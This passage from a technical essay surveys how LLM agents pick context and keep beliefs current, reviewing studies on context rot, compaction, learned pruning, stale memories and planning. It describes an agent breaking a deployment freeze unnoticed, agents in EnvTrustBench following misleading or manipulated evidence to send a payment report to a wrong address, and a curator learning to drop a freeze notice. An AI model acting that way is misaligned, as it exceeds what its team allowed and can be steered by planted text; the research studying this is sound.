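| "Deployment freeze until Monday. Please change nothing, because every change goes live at once." | (1, 5, 0) | 0.43 |
| Plans for Friday's team lunch | (0, 1, 4) | 0.06 |

For the chatty note, the top part of the formula is 16 + 0 + 0 = 16. The two lengths are √17 and √20, and dividing 16 by their product gives 0.87. For the freeze notice, the top part is 4 + 5 + 0 = 9, the lengths are √17 and √26, and the result is 0.43.

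If the program keeps two pieces, the agent reads the guide and the joke, then renames the file. The change goes live during the freeze, and the service fails to start because its start-up script still looks for the old name. Keeping three pieces would have prevented this. But in a large project, hundreds of pieces may mention configuration files or renaming, and all of them could score higher than the notice.

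The program correctly scored the notice as less similar to the request than the joke. The notice matters because it forbids every change, including renaming a file. A better embedding model might place the notice closer to this request, but one vector can hardly be close to every request that the notice forbids, from recolouring a button to deleting a database. A reranker that read the notice alongside the request might well recognise that the notice applies, but it receives only the results of the first search.

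### What extra text does to a model

Two studies from 2023 found problems with the alternative of giving the model more text and letting it work out what matters. Freda Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems, and models often failed problems they could otherwise solve. Nelson Liu and colleagues moved the passage containing an answer to different places in a long prompt. The models they tested used the passage best when it was near the beginning or the end, and worst when it was in the middle.

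Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 newer models. Chroma makes a database for retrieval, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly, but it published its code. The researchers hid one sentence in a long collection of essays or scientific papers and asked a question that only this sentence answered. One question was about the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and the answer was to write every week.

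The researchers then added distractors, which are sentences on the same subject that don't answer the question. One gave a college professor's advice and another gave the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effects were larger in longer texts. GPT models often gave a confident answer based on a distractor, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were more likely to respond that they couldn't find the answer.

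In another test, Chroma varied how closely the hidden sentence resembled the question. The models did well on short texts even when the resemblance was weak, but as the texts grew longer, accuracy fell faster for weak matches than for strong ones. Lengthening the text is similar to giving an agent several thousand files instead of ten. The models could recognise the answer in a short text but often missed it in a long one, so judging relevance and finding what is relevant were separate abilities for these models.

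These results suggest that an agent may miss the freeze notice. Similarity search tends to pick out distractors because they are on the same subject as the request. It also tends to miss weak matches, which models are most likely to overlook in a long text. But the sentence's position made no notable difference in Chroma's tests, so Liu and colleagues' finding about the middle of a prompt may not apply to newer models on this kind of task.

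The best models have since improved a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on a test in which the model must find the response to one of eight very similar requests in a long conversation. With 512,000 to 1 million tokens of text, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. With half as much text, they scored 100% and 91.5%. Distractors evidently affect the newer model much less. But the test question specifies exactly which item to find, whereas an agent asked to rename a file is not told to look for a freeze.

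Other tasks still become harder as the text grows. In GraphWalks, a model reads a list of links between points and follows them outwards from a starting point. Agentpedia reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with 1 million. Length may not be the only cause of the drop, because a longer list also describes a larger network, which is harder to search.

### Cutting down an agent's own record

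Much of the text in an agent's context window comes from its own earlier steps, including failed ones. Many agents shorten this record with simple rules. *CORVUS* (2026) describes sliding windows, which drop the oldest turns when the text gets too long, and masking, which hides tool results that seem less relevant. Other agents use compaction, in which the model replaces the record with a summary. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, current systems compact the record either when the window is nearly full or at fixed intervals, regardless of what the text contains.

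*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading open-weight models without such rules on questions that required many searches. Long before their context windows were full, the models often gave up or offered a wrong answer while saying they were unsure of it. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's attempts ended this way.

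This happened more often as the text grew longer and, among attempts of similar length, generally more often when more of the steps had made no progress. Telling GLM-4.7 to keep searching reduced the figure only from 58.2% to 57.8%. Removing or condensing old text worked much better. The table gives average accuracy across three sets of questions for the two models Xia and colleagues used to compare methods.

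| Method | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the record alone | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| Summarise when it reaches a set length | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| Summarise every ten turns | 60.7% | 58.2% |
| Summarise when the agent seems stuck | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| At a set length, drop every tool result but the last | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| Keep only the last three turns' tool results | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Keep the last three turns' results and also summarise at a set length | 62.9% | 60.2% |
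| Give parts of the task to sub-agents that return summaries | 64.9% | 57.5% |

Every method helped, even those that ignored the text's content. Summarising when the agent seemed stuck, which requires judging content, did no better than summarising at a set length. Part of the improvement came from the agent doing more work. On BrowseComp, Qwen3.5 made about 22 tool calls per question when it kept the whole record and between 40 and 58 with the other methods.

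The best current systems do far better on these questions. OpenAI reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on BrowseComp, while Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 scored about 34% to 35% with the whole record. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Xia and colleagues used a sample of 100 questions and different software.

Shortening the record can also make an agent less reliable. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on tasks in which each step depended on earlier ones, such as keeping track of several account balances. As the number of steps grew, success rates fell faster in runs that kept a shortened history than in runs that kept the full one. At the measured rates, doubling the number of steps would reduce a 50% success rate to about 39% with the full history and 33% with the shortened one.

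Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps, rather than the length of the text, causes most of the decline. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 16 steps without a mistake only 44% of the time, however little it has to read. Mittal tested mostly old models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the measured rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the arithmetic applies to any agent that sometimes makes mistakes it can't undo.

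The two studies are compatible because their tasks depended on old text to different degrees. In Xia and colleagues' searches, much of the old text recorded failed attempts, so the agents lost little by dropping it. In Mittal's tasks, later steps built on earlier reasoning, and shortening the history removed some of that reasoning. A rule such as "keep the last three turns" may therefore work for one task and fail on another, so choosing a rule requires some idea of which old text still matters.

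### Scoring text by what it changes

A passage can resemble a request without affecting what anyone should do about it. Kim (2026), in *Entropic Context Shaping*, therefore proposes measuring what a passage does to the model's answer. Suppose a model has to solve an arithmetic problem about a train. One sentence gives the train's speed and another mentions that the conductor enjoys jazz. A filter that only removes repetition would keep both, because each adds something new. Kim defines a passage's usefulness by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer:

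usefulness = log P(correct answer with the passage) − log P(correct answer without it) − λ × length

The developer sets λ, the penalty for each token. Without the penalty, a sentence that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8 scores log 4, or about 1.39. If the sentence about jazz leaves the probability at 0.2, it scores 0. A false statement that lowers the probability to 0.1 scores about −0.69.

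This definition assumes that someone knows the correct answer. For cases where nobody does, Kim suggests asking the model whether the passage seems accurate, based on its training. That may work for a claim about where a famous sports final was held, but a model's weights contain nothing about a notice posted this morning.

Kim tested the method on long conversations of about 400 turns, giving it the number of turns to pick as evidence for an answer. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the method found 26.5% of the right turns on average, compared with 15.4% for a standard keyword method. With another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it found only 2%. When choosing among whole conversations of about 6,000 tokens, it found roughly 15%, while the keyword method found 65%. Kim's explanation is that most of a long conversation has nothing to do with the question, so one useful sentence makes little difference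 to the score.

According to Kim's analysis, the score in these tests measured how much the model's predictions changed, not whether they moved towards the right answer. Kim also proves that irrelevant text will hardly change a model's predictions, given certain assumptions about the model. Results on Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems suggest that real models often violate those assumptions.

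A deeper difficulty is that the freeze notice's score depends on which answer the developer records as correct. If that answer is "rename the file", the notice gets a negative score, because reading it makes the model less likely to rename the file. It gets a positive score only if someone has already worked out that the agent should wait.

Guan, Zhao and Deng (2026), in *Decision-Aware Memory Cards*, use a language model as a judge instead of a known answer. The judge estimates what the agent would do with and without a piece of text and gives it several marks between 0 and 1. A fixed formula combines these with a cost based mainly on length:

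score = 0.34 × change in action + 0.26 × necessity + 0.28 × better outcome − 0.22 × risk of misleading − 0.08 × cost

Suppose the judge gives the freeze notice 0.9 for changing the action, 0.8 for necessity, 0.8 for a better outcome and 0.1 for the risk of misleading, and the cost term is 0.05. The notice then scores about 0.71. The joke about the file's name might get 0.05 for changing the action and 0 for both necessity and a better outcome. With the same risk and cost terms, it scores about −0.01. The scores correctly rank the notice above the joke, provided the judge's ratings reflect what the notice implies.

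The system then rewrites the selected text as short cards. Each card lists when to consult it, the evidence, what to do, what may go wrong if the agent ignores it, and where it applies. A card for the freeze might include the instruction "Until Monday, ask before changing any file."

Guan and colleagues tested the scoring on 50 real software problems. For each problem, a keyword search picked 50 files and the judge then ranked them. The top file was correct for 78% of the problems, up from 58% with the keyword search alone. But the share of correct files that reached the top ten stayed at about 71%, and for ten of the 50 problems neither method had a correct file in its top 20. The judge was good at promoting files that the keyword search had already ranked fairly high, but it could not recover files that the search had left out.

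The cards did less well in a separate test with room for only 120 tokens, where agents had a simulated success rate of 6% with cards, 11% with ordinary summaries and 2% with unedited text. In another test the method selected out-of-date items about 70% of the time, although it ranked the correct item above them. Guan and colleagues set the weights in the formula by hand and did not test whether other weights would work better.

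### Training a model to prune

Li, Lyu and colleagues trained a small model, ContextCurator, to decide what an agent should keep in its working notes. The model has about 7 billion weights and rewrites the notes after every step. A larger model, which they leave unchanged, reads the notes together with the latest web page or search result and chooses the next action. At the end of the task, the small model gets a reward of 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed.

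The training software runs each task several times and compares the rewards. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average reward is 0.25, and the software makes the notes from the successful attempt more likely and those from the other three less likely. Nobody has to label which facts were relevant. The model can learn to keep details that don't resemble the current question but matter later, such as a pair of map coordinates. Li and colleagues call these details "reasoning anchors".

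On WebArena, a test that uses realistic mock websites, the method raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's success rate from 36.4% to 41.2%. Success on map tasks rose from 10% to 33.3%, but it fell slightly on the shopping and discussion sites. On a set of search questions, success rose from 53.9% to 57.1%, while the text the agent used fell from 46,700 tokens to 6,600. With GPT-4o-mini choosing the actions on WebArena, training the small model raised the success rate from 13.9% to 21.8%.

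The method assumes that developers can check success automatically and have many similar tasks for training. The check also affects what the curator learns to keep. If a test of file renaming checks only that the new file exists, keeping a freeze notice doesn't improve the curator's score, and the curator may learn to delete it. The curator can learn to keep such notices if the test also counts a change during a freeze as a failure, but then the person who wrote the test has decided that the freeze is relevant.

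### Letting the agent search for itself

Another option is to let the agent look for what it needs. In *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Lo and Liu (2026) review 242 studies of systems that fix software problems. They distinguish systems whose steps designers lay out beforehand from agents, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

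An agent that searches for "settings.yaml" and finds no mention of it in the start-up script can then search for "settings" alone. Each result can change what the agent looks for next, whereas a single similarity search uses only the original request.

Jiang and colleagues report that agents of this kind using Claude Fable 5 resolve 80.3% of the issues in SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult set of problems from real software projects. This is good evidence that the agents can find relevant files, since an agent can rarely fix code it hasn't read. The score doesn't show how much the search method contributed, because it also depends on how well the model writes code.

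Search can also recover what a summary leaves out. OpenAI acknowledges that compaction can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. In its coding agent, Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the text of earlier windows, so it can still find a test result that its notes omit.

This approach assumes that the agent suspects something is missing and can think of what to look for. Nothing in the request suggests searching for "freeze". But people write a lot about releasing software, so a well-trained model may know that teams sometimes forbid changes for a few days, and may check for a notice before it starts. Its parametric knowledge then supplies the search term, much as an experienced programmer's would. A rule that only this team uses would be harder to find, unless the agent happened to open the document that describes it.

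### Is this the relevance problem again?

*Context Engineering 2.0* (Hua, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines context as the information that describes everything "considered relevant" to an interaction between a user and a program. This definition is reasonable for an engineer, but it doesn't explain how anyone decides what is relevant, which is the question Dreyfus and Fodor raised.

Each selection method relies on some earlier judgement. Guan and colleagues' judge reads files that a keyword search has chosen, and ContextCurator keeps what helped in tasks that somebody else designed and marked. Developers could add another model to choose better files for the judge, but that model would need its own candidates and standard of relevance. This looks like the start of Dreyfus's regress, but in practice the regress soon ends in either a simple calculation, such as a keyword score, or the weights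 of a trained network.

Giving a model more text makes it less likely that a needed fact is missing but also adds distractors, while summarising removes distractors but risks losing the fact. Even an unlimited context window would not remove this trade-off, as long as extra text made models less accurate.

But extra text may not always have that effect. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the effect is already weaker in the best models, at least when the question specifies what to find. A model that could ignore irrelevant text perfectly would lose only time and money by reading everything. Dennett's R2D1 ran out of time because it dismissed irrelevant implications one by one, whereas a network weighs all the text in its window at once. So the claim that selection is still necessary in practice is stronger than the claim that it is unavoidable in principle.

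Learned selection also answers part of the philosophers' challenge. ContextCurator learned what to keep by training on an agent's successes and failures, much as pretraining shapes which of a model's stored facts influence its output. It offers no guarantee either, but developers can measure how often it fails and train it further. It is still unclear how well it works on tasks unlike those it was trained on. A fair test would have to include some facts whose importance is as hard to spot as the freeze notice's.

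An agent can also correct many of its mistakes by searching again, but only when they have a visible effect, such as a service that fails to start. If the agent had also corrected the script, the service would have started normally, and the agent would have had no sign that it had broken the freeze. A second limit is that the models in Xia and colleagues' study often stopped searching while they still had room to continue, and did little better when told to go on.

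People miss notices too, so many software teams set the project to reject changes until the freeze is over. An agent that tries to submit the renamed file then gets an error that mentions the freeze, so it learns the decisive fact without looking for it. Someone still has to foresee that the freeze will matter, but they need to do so only once for agents and programmers alike.

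## Keeping beliefs current when the world changes

An agent can read the right file and still act on the wrong facts, because the file may change afterwards. Suppose an agent lists a project's folders at step 3 and finds "service.yaml" in "config". At step 12 a colleague moves the file. The agent's context window still contains the old listing, with nothing to mark it as out of date. At step 23 the agent writes a script that looks for the file in "config", and the script fails.

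An agent's transcript, the running record of its actions and their results, normally keeps old results alongside new ones, whereas the tea-making robot would overwrite its database entry for the cup. If the agent lists the folder again, its context window contains two conflicting listings, and the model has to work out which is current. If it doesn't, the listing from step 3 looks as reliable as one from a moment ago. Inferring answers from the text therefore avoids using outdated information only if the text mentions the change.

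Trusting the old listing is an instance of the persistence default, which is usually right. If colleagues change 20 of a project's 4,000 files in a day, assuming that a file hasn't changed since the morning is correct for 99.5% of them. Rereading everything before each step would take too long. But with this default, as with the sleeping dog strategy, the agent doesn't recheck a fact unless something reports that it has changed, so it misses the few unreported changes. Its beliefs about those facts become stale, meaning that they were true when the agent formed them but are now false.

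### How far to trust an old observation

Probability theory provides a standard for this. It represents a belief state as a probability for each state the world might be in. If the agent takes action a and then observes o, its new belief b' in each possible state s' should be:

b'(s') ∝ O(o | s', a) Σ T(s' | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over every state s that the world might have been in before. The symbol ∝ means that the results must be divided by their total so that they add up to 1. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, describe the calculation as two steps:

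- **Prediction:** T(s' | s, a) is the probability that the world goes from s to s' when the agent does a. Multiplying it by the old belief and adding up gives what the agent should expect before it looks.
- **Correction:** O(o | s', a) is the probability of observing o if the world is now in s'. Multiplying by it favours the states that fit what the agent observed.

In a simple model, either the file is still in "config" or somebody has moved it. The agent has just seen the file there, so it starts with a probability of 1 that the file is in "config". Suppose there is a 1% chance at each step that a colleague moves the file, and that nobody moves it back. If the agent doesn't look again for 20 steps, the probability that the file is still there is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

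The agent then runs a program that needs the file and gets a "file not found" error. Suppose this error appears 90% of the time if the file has moved and 5% of the time if it hasn't, perhaps because the program started in the wrong folder.

| Where the file is | Belief before the error | Chance of the error | Product | Belief after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in "config" | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.041 | 0.20 |
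| Somewhere else | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.162 | 0.80 |

A reasoner that treated persistence as certain would set the chance of a move to zero, so its belief would still be 1 after 20 steps. The error could not change that belief, and the reasoner would attribute the error to the wrong starting folder every time. An earlier version of Chattopadhayay and Halder's algorithm left out the prediction step, and this omission produces wrong beliefs whenever the world can change between observations.

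The formula does not remove the frame problem, because someone or something has to supply T. Twenty yes-or-no facts make about a million possible states, so a full table of T for one action has about a trillion entries. Most of them would only record that facts unrelated to the action don't change. A designer can shrink the table by assuming that facts change independently unless a link between them is specified. This assumption is much like the persistence default, and if the designer leaves out a link, the table will omit an indirect effect.

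### The cyclist who breaks a leg

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models detect when something a user told them is no longer true. In its main example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning the user's commute should no longer suggest the bike.

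Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict. A new message makes an old belief invalid, given ordinary knowledge of the world, and no message states that it has done so. The test has two types:

- In a direct conflict, both messages concern the same fact. A user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland.
- In a propagated conflict, a change in one fact undermines a belief about another, as the broken leg does with the cycling.

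Propagated conflicts are ramifications. As with the suitcase and its two locks, the persistence default alone leads to the wrong conclusion, here that the user still cycles to work. Only knowledge of how legs and cycling are connected can override that default. Any leading language model has this knowledge, so the test mostly measures whether the model uses it.

One of the propagated examples fits this description less well. A user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in a boot. The scorpion is evidence of a move rather than its cause, and the user may just be on holiday in the desert, so the conclusion is less certain than the one about the bike.

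Language models wrote the pairs of messages and rejected those in which the conflict was too obvious, and human experts then reviewed and edited the results. The researchers turned each message into a conversation and placed the pair among unrelated conversations, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens. They made 400 scenarios on more than 100 everyday topics and asked three things about each, which gives 1,200 queries:

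- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- a request with a false premise, such as a maintenance plan for a user who rides every day
- an ordinary request that mentions neither fact, such as a commute plan for this week

Another model graded each answer on whether it reflected the new situation, and its grades matched human grades 95.8% of the time. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed. The last two rows show memory systems built on GPT-4o-mini.

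| System | Question: direct conflict | Question: propagated conflict | False premise: direct conflict | False premise: propagated conflict | Request: direct conflict | Request: propagated conflict | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
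| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best ordinary model, at 55.2%. It did worse on propagated conflicts than on direct ones with all three kinds of query. It also recognised many changes when asked about them but ignored them when making a plan. False premises caused the most failures. Some of these failures may be due to excessive politeness. A person with a broken leg might still want a bike maintained, for example, and a good maintenance plan that didn't mention the leg would probably be marked as a failure. Failures on the ordinary requests are harder to excuse this way.

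Chao and colleagues also measured attention inside two Qwen models. While processing the newer conversation, the models paid little attention to the older one. They tended to pay relatively more attention to the newer conversation when they answered an ordinary request correctly than when they got it wrong. These results suggest that the models kept both facts and resolved the conflict, if at all, only when queried, though the correlation doesn't establish a cause. CodeLlama similarly worked out the contents of a box only when asked about that box.

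LightMem, which stores memories outside the model, had a more visible problem. Its search usually found what it needed, but the system failed afterwards. The search found the newer evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, yet LightMem still got 56.1% of those questions wrong. While storing new evidence, it found the outdated memory in 60.5% of cases but flagged only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

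These scores are for models from early 2026 or earlier. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, September 2026) still quoted 55.2% as the best model's score, without rerunning the test. Much stronger models have appeared since and would probably do better.

### Revising memories when news arrives

CUPMEM is Chao and colleagues' own prototype. Its main idea is to deal with a conflict when the new message arrives, before anyone asks a question that depends on it. It works in four steps:

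1. A language model picks out whatever the new conversation implies about changes in the user's life.
2. The system collects old memories that the change might affect. It looks in the same category, in other categories that the model thinks could be affected, and among a few results from a general search.
3. The model decides whether to keep each memory, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown.
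4. When a query arrives, the system treats only active memories as current. A stale memory counts as history, and an unknown state stops the model from falling back on the old one.

This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the improvement coming from direct questions and false premises. On ordinary requests, CUPMEM scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system. Evidently, a weak model can still fail to plan a sensible commute after the belief that the user cycles has been retired.

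Chao and colleagues wrote the categories by hand and fixed them before the test. They did not have to specify that a leg injury affects cycling, because the model supplied that connection. The software made the model check for the connection at the right time. *TEPA* (2026), which describes another system for revoking stale memories, also relies on a predefined schema for each test.

### Newer text is not always truer

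Telling agents to trust whatever is newest would be a simpler remedy, but outdated information can look new. Hu and Ramachandran gave four small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, a calendar entry for a meeting in Room B and a stored note that gave the old location, Room A. The three larger models ignored the note when it looked old. When the researchers made the note look newer and more trustworthy, the largest model followed it every time.

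Dating the note just one day later than the calendar entry caused a sharp increase. The larger models read the dates correctly, so they were applying a sensible rule to a false date. The increase disappeared when the note kept a label identifying it as a note. Accuracy was almost perfect when software resolved the conflict before it reached the model, but that software then needs some way to determine which entry is current.

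Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, tested full agents with a benchmark called EnvTrustBench. In one example, a user asks an agent to upload a payment report to a web address. The address still works, but the agent reads a page that describes it as out of date and recommends another, and the agent uses the new one. The agent dropped correct information because of a false report that it had changed, which is the reverse of keeping a stale belief.

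EnvTrustBench has 55 cases in which an agent meets a misleading claim that it could check against better evidence. The benchmark's project page, *Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale*, lists five kinds of misleading evidence, including outdated state and manipulated tool results. Across 14 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, agents took the wrong path in 3,206 of 3,850 runs (83.3%). The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, took the wrong path in 55.3% of runs.

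Results varied greatly between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never took the wrong path when deciding whether a database migration could go ahead. In the run that Sheng and colleagues examined, it identified that a downloaded program would overwrite the decision and checked the official records first. With the same setup, it was wrong every time on a task about choosing the source for billing data.

Sheng and colleagues describe their cases as stress tests, so the 83.3% figure doesn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. They also used the results of earlier runs to design later cases, which may have made those cases harder. The total doesn't separate stale evidence from evidence that was false from the start.

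All four open-source programs they examined could restrict actions, for example by requiring approval for a command, but none had a general way to track how recent a piece of evidence was. The old folder listing would therefore reach the model without any warning about its age.

Agents do better when later evidence reaches them anyway. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, researchers corrupted one important tool result in each of 3,175 question-answering runs and let the later tools work normally. In 87.5% of the runs they judged, the agent still reached the correct answer, usually without mentioning the error. Models may already have known some of the answers, but they could not already know about a recent change, such as a colleague moving a file this morning.

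### Expectations that survive the evidence

An agent can also hold a false belief about something it has just observed. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. One agent saw a knife on a countertop, then reasoned that it still needed to find a knife and went to look elsewhere.

To find out what the agents believed, Wang and colleagues added yes-or-no questions to the transcript, such as whether the key was in the box. They took the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", then subtracted the difference the same question produced without any transcript. They did this at three points in 100 cases where an agent had ignored what it saw.

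Before acting, the agents favored neither answer. After acting but before seeing the result, they strongly expected the wrong outcome. The result moved them only slightly towards the truth, and on average they still believed the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. In terms of the formula, the agents were too confident in their predictions and corrected them too little. An agent that tries to rename a file could make the same mistake if it gets a "permission denied" message and carries on as though the file had its new name.

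When the researchers added a description of the true state to the transcript, the agents' beliefs became correct and they succeeded more often. The agents could therefore act sensibly when their beliefs were right, although the description may also have helped by stating the important fact more plainly.

The proposed remedy makes the agent write down what it expected, compare that with what it observed, and then rewrite its summary of the situation. Wang and colleagues prompted DeepSeek V3.2, a large model, to reason before each action, and the remedy raised its success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks only from 47.6% to 49.8%. It helped small models more when they were trained to use it. Qwen2.5-3B's success rate rose from 13.7% to 45.3% on unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, another simulation.

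### Keeping the probabilities outside the model

Another approach uses a separate program, instead of the language model, to track the world. In Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine, this program runs the update formula. At each step the model receives the current probabilities, but not the transcript, and chooses an action.

They tested it on a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening takes away 1 point and correctly indicates which door hides the tiger 85% of the time. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5 points. If a second sound agrees, the probability that the door is safe rises to 97% and the expected value to about +6.7, so it is worth listening again.

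GPT-4o opened a door immediately in every run, whether it had only the latest observation or kept notes on its beliefs in ordinary language, and it succeeded in 32 of 40 runs either way. With the engine, it usually listened first and succeeded in 38 of 40. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because a separate set of 25 runs with the engine had a success rate of only 84%. On a larger task about attacking a computer network, with 64 possible states, there was no clear difference in reward.

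The tests also reveal little about keeping beliefs current, because the tiger stays where it is while the agent listens and the network program did not implement any changes of state. The engine helped GPT-4o weigh uncertain evidence about a fixed situation, but the formula is also meant to update beliefs when the situation changes.

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent keep its transcript and optionally consult a separate belief. In ALFWorld, the agent can query where an egg might be. The program starts with equal probabilities for every place where the game can put an egg. If the agent looks somewhere and finds no egg, the program sets that place's probability to zero and rescales the others. If there are ten possible places and the agent has searched four without finding an egg, the probability for each remaining place rises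 from 1/10 to 1/6.

This consistently helped more than a memory of what the agent had already seen. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran out of moves searching cupboards and drawers for an egg that was in the garbage can. It found the egg when it could consult the belief, because the program listed only the places that the game allows. Sonnet already completed most ALFWorld tasks without this help, so the improvement there was small.

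Setting a searched drawer's probability to zero assumes nobody will put the egg there later. That is safe in this game but not in a shared kitchen or a shared software project. Kumar and colleagues wrote the possible states, starting probabilities and update rules by hand for each game, and they don't present this approach as scalable.

### Learning what to keep and how things work

*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trains the language model itself to maintain a short record. The record contains the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions already tried at that stage, the actions available now and a few saved observations. After each step, the model decides whether to save the latest observation, estimates its progress and chooses the next action.

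PABU completed 81.0% of tasks across eight simulated environments and took 9.5 steps on average, compared with 13.0 for earlier systems. Training it requires successful example runs, with labels for progress and for which observations to keep. Language models can write these labels, but people check them. PABU's record also contains no probabilities, so a saved observation doesn't become less certain with age.

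*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of belief that a transcript mixes together. Beliefs about the present situation, such as where the mug is, last for one task, while beliefs about how the environment responds to actions, such as what it takes to cool a mug, carry over to later tasks. The second kind matters most where an environment contradicts what the model learned in pretraining.

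EvoBelief writes each belief of this second kind as a rule of the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y will happen." A surprising result can suggest a rule, but the agent can't rely on the rule until evidence from separate tasks and tests supports it. A counterexample narrows or suspends the rule, and the system retires it when repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

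One experiment changed the environment without telling the agent. A locked door had three keys. The red key matched the door's colour but never opened it. The blue key worked for the first 20 rounds and the green key for the next 20. In one of the two harder versions, EvoBelief solved 62% of rounds before the switch and 95% after it. In the other, it solved 78% before and 82% after. The same agent without learned rules solved almost none in either version. The researchers had used these runs during development, but in new runs EvoBelief still solved 69.6% of rounds, compared with 1.3% for the agent without learned rules.

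The system detects a stale rule when the rule fails, so the agent has to try the blue key and find the door still locked. A failed attempt does little harm in a game. Wang, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that experiments elsewhere may be expensive or irreversible, and suggest human approval or limits on risk.

### What people still have to write

| Method | What people supplied | What the model or system worked out |
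|---|---|---|
| CUPMEM | Categories of facts about a user | Which old memories a change affects |
| Belief-State Engine | Every possible state, and the probabilities of changes and observations | Current probabilities and which action to take |
| Belief-based world models | Possible states, starting probabilities and update rules | Current probabilities, when to consult them and which action to take |
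| PABU | Successful runs, with checked labels | What to keep in a new run |
| EvoBelief | The form of a rule and the amount of evidence it needs | The rules |

The Belief-State Engine and the belief-based world models largely restore the old burden on the designer, who has to list in advance everything that might be true. The program can't come to believe anything that is not on the list. If the designer left out the place where the egg is, that place's probability stays at zero no matter how many other places the program searches.

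The other three need much less, because a list of categories or a format for rules is far shorter than 99,500 frame axioms, and learned knowledge fills in most of the content. But the designer still decides what kinds of change the system can record. For example, a memory with a category for file locations but none for team policies could track "service.yaml" perfectly and still have nowhere to record the start of a deployment freeze.

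Pretraining might also supply some of the missing probabilities of change. A language model has learned that people's birthplaces never change, that their jobs change every few years and that the files in a busy project may change within the hour. Chattopadhayay and Halder mention a language model's general knowledge as one possible source for the numbers in T. An agent could use such estimates to decide which old observations to check again. But the estimate for "service.yaml" depends on who is reorganising the "config" folder this week, which the agent will know only if it has read the right message.

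## Acting on conditions nobody checked

An agent that hasn't read that message can still look in the "config" folder just before it uses the file. But it can't check every condition that an action depends on, because nobody can even list them all, as McCarthy's rowboat example showed. Any agent will leave most conditions unchecked, so it matters a lot which ones it chooses to check.

### What a robot checked in 1972

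Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute faced this choice when they used the planning program STRIPS to control a real robot. An action might not have its intended result, or a sensor might give a wrong reading. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, noted that making a new plan after every step would remove many of these problems but take too much computation. They used execution monitoring instead. While the robot carried out its plan, a program called PLANEX checked the conditions that the rest of the plan depended on. Fikes (1971) had described an early version of PLANEX in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*.

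Suppose the robot is in Room 1 and has to fetch a box from Room 2. Its plan is to go through the door and then push the box back through it. For each point in the plan, the system collects the preconditions of all the remaining actions, then leaves out any that an earlier remaining action will bring about. This gives three short lists:

- Before the robot sets off, it must be in Room 1, the box must be in Room 2 and a door must connect the rooms.
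- Before it pushes the box, the robot and the box must both be in Room 2 and the door must connect the rooms.
- When it has finished, the box must be in Room 1.

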